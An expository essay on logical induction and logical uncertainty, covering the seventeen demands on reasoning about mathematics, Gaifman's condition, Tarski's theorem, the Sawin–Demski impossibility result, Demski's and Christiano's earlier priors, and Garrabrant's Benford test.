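# Logical induction as proof that demands on reasoning about mathematics can be met together

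## Uncertainty about mathematics and the demands placed on it

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a claim whose truth logic or computation already determines, but which the reasoner has not yet worked out. Examples are a mathematician's uncertainty about an unproved conjecture and a programmer's uncertainty about the output of a program that would take a year to run. Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to such claims and improving them with further thought. Five researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, developed it. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues gathered seventeen demands that philosophers, statisticians and logicians had made on this kind of reasoning, mostly since 1950. They proved that one computable algorithm meets twelve of them at once, though it meets most of those twelve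 only in the limit of unlimited thinking time.

To separate logical uncertainty from the ordinary kind, the paper describes a computer with an input wire and an output wire. Even if we know which algorithm it runs, we may be unsure of the output because we do not know the input, which might depend on a coin toss we did not see. Or we may know everything about the set-up but not have done the calculation, as when the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even. This second kind of uncertainty is logical, and unlike uncertainty about the coin, we can resolve it by thinking, without any new observation of the world.

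People often assign probabilities to the second kind of uncertainty. Yuan (2016) points out in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* that most people would give each of the ten possible values of the 10^100th digit of π a probability of about 1/10, even though the digit isn't random. Yuan's other example is whether some very large number N is prime. Before testing N for divisibility, a reasonable guess is 1/ln N, or about 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100. Experts also assign probabilities to whole proofs. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and the AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of the primes, in about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. James Maynard of Oxford was "98 or 99%" certain that the proof was correct, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. The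 code was already public and either was a proof or was not, so his remaining 1 or 2% of doubt was almost all logical uncertainty.

Partial results are harder to turn into numbers. The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that some gap smaller than 70 million recurs infinitely often, and Garrabrant and colleagues report that they were tempted to raise their confidence in the conjecture. It is hard to say by how much they should have raised it, and the same question arises with each later improvement. Mathematicians had brought the bound down to 246 by 2014, and in the summer of 2026 it fell to 240, then 212, then 186, according to Chip.pl's *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (2026). The conjecture was still open in September 2026. Bayes' theorem, the natural tool for revising a probability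 in light of new evidence, gives no help here.

### Logical omniscience

The reason lies in one of the elementary laws of probability. If A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A, because B is true in every situation in which A is true. Now let φ stand for the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and suppose that the claim is true. Then it is a mathematical truth, and "1+1=2" implies it, as does everything else. So

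Pr(1+1=2) ≤ Pr(φ),

and anyone who obeys the law must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument applied to the negation forces Pr(φ) down to 0. Either way the sensible answer of 10% breaks the rules.

A reasoner who obeys the laws of probability has to know every logical consequence of what they already believe, a requirement philosophers call logical omniscience. Such a perfect Bayesian learns nothing from a calculation, because their probabilities already reflect the answer. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) traces the problem to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 work on the logic of knowledge, in which anyone who knows some things also knows everything that follows from them. The statistician I. J. Good had noticed the probabilistic version in 1950.

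One repair is to waive the law until the reasoner has proved that A implies B, and several writers have proposed versions of this. It doesn't settle what the probabilities should be before the proof is found, which is the only time the reasoner needs them. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives an example where this matters, in which an agent can read another agent's program and wants to know whether that agent will cooperate with it. The first agent has to decide how confident to be while it is still searching for a proof.

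### Terms from logic and computing

A theory is a set of axioms from which one proves sentences. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, whose axioms govern the addition and multiplication of whole numbers. A theorem is a sentence that the theory proves, such as "1+1=2". An independent sentence is one that the theory neither proves nor refutes, such as, for PA, the sentence "PA is consistent", which means that no proof from PA's axioms ends in a contradiction.

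A Π1 sentence (read "pi-one") has the form "for every number x, ...", where a computation can check each case. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a slow program, prg, that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although no general proof of this exists. The sentence "for every x, prg(x) is 0, 1 or 2" is then a true Π1 sentence. Each case is a theorem, because running the program on that input proves it, but the general sentence is independent. The twin prime conjecture, in its usual form, is not a Π1 sentence. A single case is the claim that a twin pair exists above some number N, and if none existed, the search for one would never stop.

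The definition of coherent probabilities starts with worlds, each of which assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence, and keeps only those that do not contradict the theory. A coherent reasoner spreads a total probability of 1 over these worlds, and the probability of a sentence is the share that goes to worlds where it is true. Theorems are true in all of them and so get probability 1. Independent sentences are true in some and false in others, so a coherent reasoner may give "PA is consistent" a probability of 0.9, provided that the negation gets 0.1. In Yuan's interpretation, coherent probabilities over PA can express doubt about which of the structures satisfying the axioms is the real system of whole numbers, but not about a digit of π.

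A function is computable if some program outputs its value for every input and then stops. The nth digit of π is computable. Whether a given sentence is a theorem of PA is not computable, but it is limit-computable, meaning that a program's outputs approach the answer without ever showing how close they are. For example, a program can give every sentence the value 0, search through all possible proofs, and change a sentence's value to 1 when it finds a proof. Every sentence eventually gets the right value, but a sentence still at 0 after a million steps may have no proof or a very long one. The values in this example can only go up. For limit-computable quantities in general, no finite stage shows even whether the current output is too high or too low, as Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) stress in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*.

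A computation runs in polynomial time if the number of steps for input n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n⁵. Trying all the settings of n switches does not run in polynomial time, because there are 2ⁿ of them. Polynomial time is the usual stand-in for "efficient", but a rough one. Finding the nth digit of π takes polynomial time in this sense, yet nobody can find the 10^100th. Writing a sentence down is also different from determining whether it is true. One can quickly write "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" for any n, however long prg takes to run.

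### The seventeen demands

It was never clear what would count as solving the problem of logical uncertainty, so researchers tended to list the properties a good solution should have. The 2016 paper collects these properties in an informally worded list. The numbers below are the paper's.

Three demands concern the method itself and its consistency.

1. The method for assigning and revising probabilities must be computable. A reasoner can always learn more logic by thinking longer, so the job never ends, but a program has to be able to carry out each stage of it.
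2. The beliefs that the reasoner approaches, given ever more time, must be coherent. The logician Haim Gaifman first made this precise in 1964.
3. The beliefs must also be roughly coherent along the way. "prg(7)=0" and "prg(7)=1" exclude each other. Once a reasoner has noticed this, the two probabilities should add up to no more than 1, even if prg(7) is still years from finishing.

The next two are about statistics.

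4. Where a reasoner knows nothing else that bears on a claim, its probability should match the rate at which similar claims are true. "The nth digit of π is a 7" should get about 10% for large n, as long as there is no quick way of predicting the digits.
5. The reasoner should be well calibrated. Of the claims that get a probability of 30%, about 30% should turn out true, and 80% would be a bad sign.

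Then come four demands about keeping an open mind and learning from experience.

6. Extreme confidence needs a proof. This is non-dogmatism, and it extends an old piece of advice to statisticians, Cromwell's law: never give a probability of 0 or 1 to anything that logic leaves open, because Bayes' theorem can never move such a probability again.
7. The same should hold for whole theories, including those with infinitely many axioms, provided that they are consistent and a program can list the axioms. PA is one of these. Suppose that a reasoner's confidence in the axioms taken together shrinks by a tenth with each axiom added. After n axioms it has fallen to 0.9ⁿ, which tends to 0, so the reasoner ends up ruling out PA without having doubted any one axiom very much. Demand 7 forbids this.
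8. Given enough time, the reasoner should predict sequences of observations as well as the universal semimeasure, up to a constant factor. That is Ray Solomonoff's idealised predictor from the 1960s, which gives some probability to every computable sequence and more to the simpler ones. It is not itself computable.
9. There should be conditional probabilities ("how likely is A, supposing B?") that come close to satisfying Bayes' theorem and the other demands. Exact obedience to both Bayes' theorem and coherence would take logical omniscience again.

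Two demands concern what the reasoner believes about itself.

10. Whoever knows something should know that they know it. Hintikka proposed this in 1962.
11. A reasoner at work on a hard problem should expect its later beliefs about the problem to be more accurate than its present ones. In formal proof systems strong versions of such self-trust are impossible, but human mathematicians seem to manage it most of the time.

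Demand 12 stands alone.

12. It should not be possible in practice to run a Dutch book against the reasoner. A Dutch book is a set of bets that the reasoner considers fair and that together are certain to lose money. The words "in practice" do the work here. If a reasoner will buy or sell a bet on the 87,653rd digit at odds of one in ten, anyone who has computed the digit can take the right side and win for certain, so only the logically omniscient are safe from every Dutch book. Garrabrant and colleagues build their whole method on a weaker form of the demand, in which the opponent has to work out a betting strategy in polynomial time.

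The last five have less in common.

13. As the reasoner checks more and more cases of a true Π1 sentence, its belief in the general sentence should approach certainty. This is Gaifman inductivity, again from 1964. For the program above, a reasoner who sees outputs of 0, 1 or 2 on input after input should in the end be sure that there will never be a 3.
14. The algorithm should run efficiently and be usable.
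15. It should be able to concentrate on the claims that matter to a decision, and spend only as much effort on them as the decision needs. The statistician Leonard Savage asked in 1967 for a probability theory that counted the cost of thinking.
16. It should give reasonable answers to questions about impossible situations. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction. Yet a mathematician whom one asks what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false may well reply that there would be elliptic curves that are not modular, which is a sensible thing to say.
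17. When the reasoner thinks of a new theory, evidence it already had should be able to count in the theory's favour. Astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before general relativity explained it, and physicists still took the explanation as strong support. A perfect Bayesian has considered every theory from the start, so old evidence has no extra support to give.

### What an existence proof does for such a list

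A list of attractive demands may be impossible for any reasoner to meet in full. Suppose a whole number must be even, prime, and greater than 2. Any two of these demands can be met together, since 2 is even and prime, 4 is even and greater than 2, and 3 is prime and greater than 2. But no number meets all three. Similarly, showing that one proposal about logical uncertainty meets demands 1 and 2 while another meets 4 and 5 doesn't show that all the demands can be met together. A single example that meets them all proves that they are jointly satisfiable. Logicians prove sets of axioms consistent in the same way, by exhibiting a structure in which all the axioms hold. Because demand 1 is on this list, the example has to be an algorithm.

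If a proof shows that no example exists, at least one demand must be dropped or weakened. Such proofs exist for some combinations on this list, but they do not establish which demand to give up. Mercier and colleagues write that an impossibility result "clearly lays out the options", but the options in their own case were less clear. They had three conditions on probabilities over arithmetic that could not all hold if the probabilities were to be definable in arithmetic. It seemed at first that any of the three could be relaxed, but the third turned out to follow from an assumption built into the first two, so dropping it alone would have changed nothing.

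An example also cannot show that each demand is a good one or that the list is complete. Garrabrant and colleagues themselves doubt demand 10. Perhaps a reasoner may know some things without knowing that it knows them, and if not, it is hard to say where the regress of knowing that one knows should stop. Demand 3 is needed because a reasoner could satisfy demand 2 and still give a probability of 100% to both "prg(7)=0" and "prg(7)=1" until the program finished, correcting itself only then. There may be further demands that nobody has thought to write down.

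The demands as people state them are less precise than the versions used in a proof. To formalize "a good reasoner should be well calibrated", one has to say over which claims, after how long and with what margin of error, and a generous choice can make the demand easy to meet. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that people may disagree about whether a reasoner really meets a demand if it does so only in the limit, or with errors that shrink very slowly. Running time matters only if a demand limits it, as demand 14 does. An algorithm that needs longer than the age of the universe to form a useful opinion about the 87,653rd digit of π can still show that the other demands can be met together.

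## 1950–2013: coherent priors over arithmetic and why none can be computed

Some of the seventeen demands come from philosophers and statisticians who asked what a person with limited time to think ought to believe. Others come from logicians who were looking for priors, the probabilities an ideal reasoner would give to every sentence of arithmetic before seeing any evidence. The logicians' demands are the ones that conflict with computability.

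### Good, Savage, Hacking and Garber

I. J. Good noticed in 1950 that the laws of probability require logical omniscience. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, he wanted the method of assigning probabilities to be computable (demand 1), and he proposed a weaker form of coherence for reasoners with limited time (demand 3). Leonard Savage took up the problem in 1967. He wanted a theory that accounts for the effort of thinking, and he wanted probabilities to match the rate at which similar claims are true (demand 4).

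Also in 1967, Ian Hacking weakened the betting argument for the laws of probability. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had argued that anyone who breaks these laws will accept a Dutch book. By that standard, everyone who is not logically omniscient would be irrational, so Hacking required a reasoner to respect an implication only after proving it.

This excuses ordinary people, but it also excuses reasoners whose probabilities are badly wrong. Suppose a reasoner prices "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 90 cents on the dollar for every large n, and spreads the other 10 cents over the other nine digits. Those prices respect every implication the reasoner has proved. If about one in ten of these digits is a 7, someone who keeps selling the reasoner bets on 7 will get rich, yet nothing the reasoner has proved shows that any single batch of bets is certain to lose. Hacking's argument doesn't include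 an opponent who learns from a track record, and it doesn't limit what an opponent may compute. In 1990, Ellery Eells found flaws in Hacking's solution but still wanted some weaker Dutch book condition. Garrabrant and colleagues call Hacking's methods unsatisfactory but close in spirit to their own.

Daniel Garber's contribution, in 1983, was the suggestion that a solution to logical omniscience would also help with old evidence (demand 17).

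### Gaifman's condition

Rudolf Carnap set up the first programme for defining probabilities on the sentences of a formal language. He covered only a fragment of such a language, which had a list of names and a few simple properties but no way to write "for every x" or "for some x". Hilary Putnam thought this fragment was far too limited. Mercier and colleagues take two conditions from Putnam's papers. The language should be rich enough for the whole of empirical science, and the probabilities should be accessible, meaning that one could build a learning machine that uses them.

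In 1964 Haim Gaifman moved to full first-order languages, which do have "for every" and "for some". He then needed a rule connecting the probability of a general sentence to the probabilities of its cases. For the whole numbers, the rule is

Pr(for some x, ψ(x)) = sup over n of Pr(ψ(0) or ψ(1) or ... or ψ(n)).

The supremum, "sup", is the smallest number that is at least as large as every value on the right. Lengthening the disjunction never lowers its probability, and Gaifman's condition requires the probability of "some x has ψ" to equal the limit of these probabilities as the disjunction grows. Equivalently, the probability of "every x has ψ" must equal the limit of the probability of "ψ(0) and ψ(1) and ... and ψ(n)" as n grows.

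Gaifman's condition is hard to object to if 0, 1, 2 and so on are the only numbers. But the axioms of PA also have models with extra numbers, larger than all the ordinary ones. In some of these models the sentence "PA is inconsistent" is true, because an extra number satisfies PA's definition of a code for a proof of a contradiction, although no ordinary number does. A coherent reasoner can therefore give "some x codes a proof of a contradiction" probability 0.1 while giving every finite disjunction of its cases probability 0, which Gaifman's condition forbids.

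### Why the condition makes probability equal truth

A coherent prior over arithmetic that satisfies Gaifman's condition must give every true sentence probability 1 and every false one probability 0. Mercier and colleagues prove this by induction on the quantifiers ("for every" and "for some") at the front of a sentence.

Logicians sort sentences by how these quantifiers alternate. A Σ1 sentence is like a Π1 sentence but begins with "for some x" instead of "for every x". A Π2 sentence, such as the twin prime conjecture, has the form "for every x there is some y such that ...", and a Σ2 sentence has the form "there is some x such that for every y ...". The sequence continues with Σ3, Π3 and so on, and every sentence of arithmetic is equivalent to one in it.

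The induction goes as follows.

1. If a finite computation settles a sentence, PA proves it or refutes it. Coherence then gives it probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.
2. Suppose that probability equals truth for all sentences up to some level, and take a sentence "for some x, ψ(x)" whose cases lie at that level. If it is true, some case ψ(k) is true and has probability 1. So does every disjunction that includes ψ(k), and the supremum is 1.
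3. If it is false, every case is false and has probability 0. A finite disjunction of them has at most the sum of their probabilities, which is 0, and the supremum is 0.
4. A "for every" sentence is the negation of a "for some" sentence, so its probability is 1 minus a value that step 2 or 3 has already fixed. This completes the next level.

Mercier and colleagues start their proof with Σ1 sentences, relying on the fact that PA proves all the true ones. But PA cannot refute some false ones, such as "PA is inconsistent", and Gaifman's condition is needed to give that sentence probability 0. The theorem still holds, because starting the proof one level lower, with finite computations, fixes this gap.

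A reasoner who meets the condition therefore has no uncertainty about arithmetic. Nor can anyone write such a prior down, because Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth. Suppose the sentences are numbered, so that formulas can be about them, and a formula T holds of exactly the true ones. List the formulas with one free variable as φ0, φ1, φ2 and so on, and let D(x) be the formula "T does not hold of the sentence φx(x)". D is on the list, say as φd, so D(d) is the sentence φd(d). By the definition of D, D(d) is true exactly when T does not hold of D(d), which is exactly when D(d) is not true. This is a contradiction, so no such T can exist.

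Any limit-computable function can be defined in arithmetic by a formula that describes the program and the value its outputs settle on. So no program can approach the probabilities of a coherent prior that satisfies Gaifman's condition, even with unlimited time.

### The price of an open mind

Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, accepted this. They gave every arithmetical truth probability 1, so their framework cannot represent doubt about a digit of π. They studied uncertainty about observations, such as coin tosses, described in a language that also contains arithmetic. The probabilities of finite combinations of observations determine all the others, so they called a prior definable or computable if just those probabilities are. Their framework matters for the later work because of what they proved about dogmatism, their word for giving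 a consistent sentence probability 0.

Dogmatism matters because of a convergence theorem. If two people start from definable priors that give 0 to the same sentences, then with probability 1 their opinions about every hypothesis converge as evidence accumulates. But no evidence can change a probability of 0, and Gaifman and Snir showed that every computable prior gives 0 to some sentences that could be true.

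The argument uses an idea of Putnam's. Given any computable prior over an endless series of coin tosses, a program can generate a series that the prior cannot learn, even though the series follows a fixed rule. At each toss, the program works out which result the prior considers less likely given the results so far, and makes that the next result. The program may be unable to compare a probability with 1/2 exactly, so it only ensures that each chosen result has a conditional probability of at most 1/2 + 1/k, for any k fixed beforehand. With k = 10, the prior probability that the first m tosses all follow the rule is at most 0.6ᵐ, which for m = 100 is below 1 in 10²². However many times the rule has been right, the prior gives it a probability of at most 0.6 of being right on the next toss.

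A less dogmatic prior can do better on this series, but it has to be more complex. Gaifman and Snir ranked the complexity of priors in levels Δ1, Δ2, Δ3 and so on, where Δ1 means computable and Δ2 means limit-computable. They proved that at each level some prior gives positive probability to every sentence that any prior of the level below leaves open. Even so, every definable prior gives probability zero to the same consistent hypothesis, that the nth toss lands heads exactly when the nth sentence of arithmetic is true. If a definable prior gave this hypothesis positive probability, one could define truth in arithmetic, which Tarski's theorem rules out, because the nth sentence would be true if and only if the prior gave positive probability to the hypothesis combined with "toss n is heads".

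### The prior of Hutter, Lloyd, Ng and Uther

Thirty years later, in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012) sought a prior that an automated reasoner could use. They worked in higher-order logic, which also allows quantifying over functions and properties. They wanted a prior that is consistent with what the reasoner knows, reduces to ordinary deduction when all the probabilities are 0 or 1, allows Bayesian learning, and can confirm universal hypotheses.

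Suppose a reasoner sees one black raven after another. Let h be the prior probability that every raven is black, and let cₙ be the prior probability that the first n ravens are. Since the hypothesis implies that the first n ravens are black, its probability after n black ravens is h/cₙ. If h is 0.1 and cₙ falls towards 0.1, this ratio tends to 1 and the reasoner approaches certainty. If cₙ falls only towards 0.2, the ratio tends to 1/2, and if h is 0, it stays at 0. The reasoner therefore approaches certainty only if h is positive and cₙ tends to h, which is Gaifman's condition.

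Hutter and colleagues name the requirement of positive probability after Antoine Augustin Cournot, who held that an event of probability zero, singled out in advance, will not happen. In its strong form, every satisfiable sentence gets a positive probability. This contradicts Gaifman's condition, which gives probability 0 to "PA is inconsistent", a sentence that is satisfiable in a model with extra numbers. They therefore use a weaker form, which requires positive probability only for sentences with a "separating" model, where any two different functions differ on some object that the language can name. For arithmetic, this leaves only the ordinary numbers. They prove that a prior can confirm every universal hypothesis that has a separating model if and only if it meets both Gaifman's condition and the weaker Cournot condition.

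Such priors exist. One can list all the sentences that have a separating model, choose one such model for each, and give these models weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the models in which it is true. Every sentence on the list then gets at least the weight of its own model, and Gaifman's condition holds in the mixture because it holds in each model.

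No program can make that list, though, and a cleverer construction would not help. Once the prior is conditioned on the axioms of arithmetic, the induction above applies, and the probabilities of arithmetical sentences are their truth values. If the prior were limit-computable, these conditional probabilities would be too, since they are ratios of limit-computable numbers, but Tarski's theorem also rules this out. So the prior meets demand 13 and goes as far towards demand 6 as Gaifman's condition allows, but it fails demand 1.

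### The theorem of Sawin and Demski

Demand 13 asks for less than Gaifman's condition, since it concerns only Π1 sentences rather than sentences of every level. In July 2013, at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Will Sawin, then at Princeton, and Abram Demski, then at the University of Southern California, ruled out many of the ways to meet even this weaker demand. MIRI's *New report* (2014) announced the release of their write-up in December 2014.

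Their theorem needs very little coherence. Suppose that a reasoner's probabilities have these properties:

- A program computes the probability Pₙ(φ) of each sentence φ on each day n, and these settle towards a limit P∞(φ). This is demand 1.
- P∞ is 1 for every true Π1 sentence. This is demand 13.
- P∞(not A) = 1 − P∞(A), and a "for every" sentence is never more probable than one of its cases. This is the weak form of demand 2.
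- Every true Π2 sentence has a positive limiting probability. This is a weak form of demand 6.

No reasoner can have all four. The proof starts with a false Π2 sentence, "for every x there is some y such that θ(x,y)". This sentence fails for some number k, so "for every y, not θ(k,y)" is a true Π1 sentence. By demand 13 the Π1 sentence has probability 1, so its negation, "there is some y such that θ(k,y)", has probability 0. That negation is one of the cases of the Π2 sentence, which cannot be more probable than any of its cases. So every false Π2 sentence has limiting probability 0.

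Every true Π2 sentence has a positive limiting probability by assumption. It follows that a Π2 sentence φ is true exactly when P∞(φ) is greater than 0, and this can be put in another way:

there are a positive fraction q and a day s such that, on every later day t, Pₜ(φ) > q.

A computation can check "Pₜ(φ) > q", so this is a Σ2 formula. It defines truth for Π2 sentences, but Tarski's argument, applied one level at a time, shows that no Σ2 formula can do this. Let φ₀, φ₁, … be only the Π2 formulas with one free variable, and let D(x) be "the Σ2 formula does not hold of φₓ(x)". The negation of a Σ2 formula is Π2, so D is on the list, and the contradiction follows as before.

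The argument also produces the sentence that causes the trouble. Let δ be the Π2 sentence D(d), which is true exactly when its own limiting probability is 0. If δ were false, the first part of the proof would give it a limiting probability of 0, which would make it true. So δ is true, and its limiting probability is 0. A reasoner with the first three properties therefore becomes certain that a true sentence is false, and that sentence has the same logical form as the twin prime conjecture. Sawin and Demski state the conclusion more cautiously in their abstract, where they attribute "arbitrarily low limiting probabilities" to some short true Π2 statements.

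Demand 6 conflicts directly with demand 13 if it is read as requiring every independent sentence to keep a probability strictly between 0 and 1. On this strict reading, "PA is consistent" must stay below 1, but it is also a true Π1 sentence, so demand 13 requires its probability to go to 1. Sawin and Demski's theorem is stronger because it assumes only that true sentences keep a probability above 0. The conflict therefore remains even if a defender of demand 13 gives up the strict reading, arguing that checking every case of a Π1 sentence is as good as a proof.

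### How computable a coherent prior can be

Mercier and colleagues showed in 2026 that if Gaifman's condition is dropped, priors that are coherent over PA exist at the limit-computable level, Δ2, but no lower.

Mercier and colleagues prove existence with a standard construction. Starting from the axioms, it goes through all the sentences in order and adds each one unless the collection so far refutes it, in which case it adds the negation. The result is a completion of PA, a consistent set that contains the axioms and, for every sentence, either the sentence or its negation. A program can approximate this completion by assuming that no refutation exists until it finds one, then redoing its later choices. Each choice changes only finitely often. Giving probability 1 to everything in the completion and 0 to everything else yields a coherent and limit-computable prior, but it is useless for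 learning because no evidence can change it. They therefore mix several such priors, built from different starting assumptions about observations, with weights that add up to 1. The mixture responds to evidence, but it is still dogmatic because PA has infinitely many completions and a finite mixture gives probability 0 to some independent sentences.

To see why nothing simpler works, suppose a program could compute a coherent reasoner's probabilities to any desired accuracy. Another program could then use it to build a completion of PA, again by going through the sentences in order. At each step, it computes the probability of the whole collection with the sentence added and with its negation added, more and more accurately, until one is shown to be above 0, and it keeps that one. At least one is positive, so the search ends. The collection never becomes inconsistent, because contradictions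 have probability 0.

But no program can decide membership in a completion of PA. Suppose one could. Tarski's trick with the list gives a sentence G that PA proves equivalent to "the program answers 'no' about G". PA proves the outcome of every finished computation. So if the answer is "no", PA proves G, and the answer should have been "yes". If the answer is "yes", PA refutes G, and the answer should have been "no".

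Requiring only a program that approaches each probability from below, without showing how far it has to go, doesn't avoid the problem. Coherence makes the probability of φ equal to 1 minus that of its negation, so a lower bound on either probability gives an upper bound on the other. As the program approaches both from below, the upper and lower bounds on each converge, which lets us compute both probabilities to any desired accuracy.

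### Why Gaifman inductivity has to go

Garrabrant and colleagues state without proof that demands 1, 2 and 13 cannot hold together. If Gaifman's condition is required for sentences of all levels, this follows from Tarski's theorem, as above. Their demand 13 covers only Π1 sentences, and for that version the argument about completions works again one level up.

Suppose that P∞ is the limit of computable beliefs Pₜ, is coherent, and equals 1 on every true Π1 sentence. A machine that can determine whether any given program halts can then compute P∞(φ) to any accuracy. To get within 1/1000, it looks for a day s after which Pₜ(φ) is never more than 1/1000 away from Pₛ(φ). It checks each s by determining whether a search for a later day t that breaks this bound would halt. Such an s exists because Pₜ(φ) converges, and Pₛ(φ) is then within 1/1000 of P∞(φ). From these approximations, the machine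 can build a completion X of PA as before. X contains every true Π1 sentence because the negation of each has probability 0.

X is also limit-computable. An ordinary program can imitate the machine by guessing that programs never stop, and starting again whenever one does. Each day, this program answers whether a given sentence belongs to X, and its answers eventually settle on the right one. Now let G be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to "from some day on, the program always answers 'no' about G".

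If the answers settle on "no" after some day s, then "on every day after s the program answers 'no' about G" is a true Π1 sentence. X contains this sentence and therefore G, so the answers should have settled on "yes". If the answers instead settle on "yes" after some day s, X contains the true Π1 sentence "on every day after s the program answers 'yes' about G". This sentence refutes G, so G is not in X and the answers should have settled on "no". Both cases lead to a contradiction, so P∞ cannot exist.

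This proof does not use non-dogmatism, so dropping demand 6 would not make demand 13 achievable. One of demand 13, coherence in the limit, and computability has to be given up. Without computability there is no algorithm, and without coherence in the limit the reasoner could go on violating the laws of probability after unlimited thought. Giving up demand 13 does the least harm. The reasoner can still become certain of each output of the program prg, one input at a time, though it may stay at 95% forever on the general sentence that prg never outputs anything but 0, 1 or 2. This is defensible for someone who assumes only the axioms of PA, because those axioms allow worlds with an extra number for which prg outputs something else.

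The 2026 theorem also limits what demand 2 can require. If a program computes a reasoner's probabilities for all sentences on day n, those probabilities break the laws of coherence somewhere, however large n is. Only the limit can be coherent, and by the same theorem no program can tell in general how far away the limit still is. Mercier and colleagues therefore think such priors are of no use to finite beings. According to *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, Demski had proposed a coherent and computably approximable prior in 2012, before the 2013 workshop.

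## 2012–2016: computable proposals that met some demands and missed others

Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) defines a prior by building theories out of random sentences. A random process writes sentences one symbol at a time, so that short sentences come up more often than long ones. It draws sentences forever and adds each one to a collection if it is consistent with those already there. The prior probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up in the collection. For a prior over arithmetic, the collection can start with the axioms of PA.

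These probabilities are coherent. The process eventually draws every theorem and keeps it, because a theorem cannot contradict a consistent collection. Theorems therefore get probability 1. The process keeps exactly one of a sentence and its negation, since keeping either rules out the other, so their probabilities add up to 1. Any sentence that the axioms do not refute has some chance of being drawn first. This holds for both an independent sentence and its negation, so the sentence gets a probability strictly between 0 and 1, as demand 6 requires.

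No program can carry out this process exactly, because no program can tell in general whether a collection is consistent. Each time Demski's approximation adds a sentence, it spends t steps looking for a contradiction and removes the sentence if it finds one. It continues until the collection contains either A or its negation, then starts a new collection with a larger t. Every contradiction has a finite proof, so as t grows, fewer samples contain a contradiction that the search missed. The share of samples that contain A approaches A's prior probability. So it was known four years before logical induction that demands 1, 2 and 6 could be met together.

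Demski notes that the probability of a general sentence does not go to 1 as more of its cases turn out true. No computable proposal with a coherent limit can avoid this, by the argument about completions of PA.

A more serious problem for logical uncertainty is that a coherent prior cannot express doubt about a digit of π. Only the approximations can, and coherence in the limit does not constrain any single approximation, which is why demand 3 is on the list.

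### Statistics and the order of drawing

At a MIRI workshop in December 2013, Paul Christiano pointed out that Demski's prior also handles statistical information badly. Hahn's *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* gives an example with 10^100 sentences, φ(1), φ(2) and so on, that have no logical connections between them. If the starting collection includes the statement that exactly 90% of these sentences are true, each should get a probability of about 0.9.

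Demski's process in effect tosses a fair coin for each sentence as it draws it. After about 2 × 10^99 tosses it has 10^99 false sentences, the most that the statement allows, so it has to make the rest true. Sentences drawn after that point are therefore almost certainly true. But short sentences tend to be drawn early, so φ(1) wrongly gets a probability of about 0.5, as does φ(c) for any hundred-digit number c that has a short formula.

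Hahn's note also describes a way of relaxing coherence for a mathematician who can keep only a finite set S of sentences in mind. The laws of probability apply only within S. Two equivalent sentences, for example, must have the same probability only if the proof of their equivalence uses nothing but sentences in S. A theorem whose proof goes outside S can remain uncertain. Many assignments of probabilities satisfy these weaker laws, and Christiano suggested choosing the one that maximises a quantity like entropy. In its simplest version this is

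−Σ μ(φ) P(φ) log P(φ),

where the sum runs over the sentences in S, and μ(φ) is a weight that halves with each extra symbol. Maximising it keeps the probabilities about as even as the laws allow. Since the laws are linear equations, standard methods can find the maximum efficiently when S is not too large.

Evenness does not guarantee the right frequencies. Suppose S contains the nine possible claims about the first digit of some enormous power of 3, along with a statement that exactly one of them is true. If nothing else in S bears on the digit, the formula gives each claim a probability of about 1/9. But about 30% of powers of 3 begin with a 1, and fewer than 5% begin with a 9. Hahn did not consider any of the workshop's ideas a complete proposal.

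Christiano published a longer treatment, *Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics*, in June 2014. He had earlier co-written *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, a report on self-reference. MIRI's announcement of the 2014 report describes a tractable algorithm that assigns probabilities to sentences and updates them on observations. The main difficulty was to relax logical consistency enough that a limited reasoner could meet it, without losing useful inferences or the ability to learn from evidence. Christiano also treated mathematical theories as hidden structure behind physical observations, so that an observation could be evidence about an abstract mathematical fact. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues group this report with Hacking's work because in both, the reasoner respects an implication only after proving it.

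### The Benford test

Scott Garrabrant, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, had been working with Demski on a different proposal, which repeatedly looked for sentences whose probabilities should have added up to 1 but did not, and adjusted those probabilities. Garrabrant recalls in *History of the Development of Logical Induction* that they gave it up because observing that A implies B could drastically lower the probability of B. The laws of probability forbid this, because "A implies B" is true whenever B is true, so learning the implication can never lower the probability of B.

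In August 2014 the two visited MIRI, where they discussed the probability that a late digit of π is 0. Soon afterwards Garrabrant proposed a test for any method of assigning probabilities to such claims. He named it after Benford's law, under which the first digit in many collections of numbers is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d), or about 0.301 for d = 1. Powers of 3 provably follow the law.

The test uses a sequence of powers of 3 that soon becomes too large to calculate. Its first term is 3³ = 27 and its second is 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987. The third, written 3↑³3, is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, 3^3^3^..., and nobody will probably ever know its first digit. If someone has to give a quick probability that this digit is a 1, 0.301 seems the only reasonable answer.

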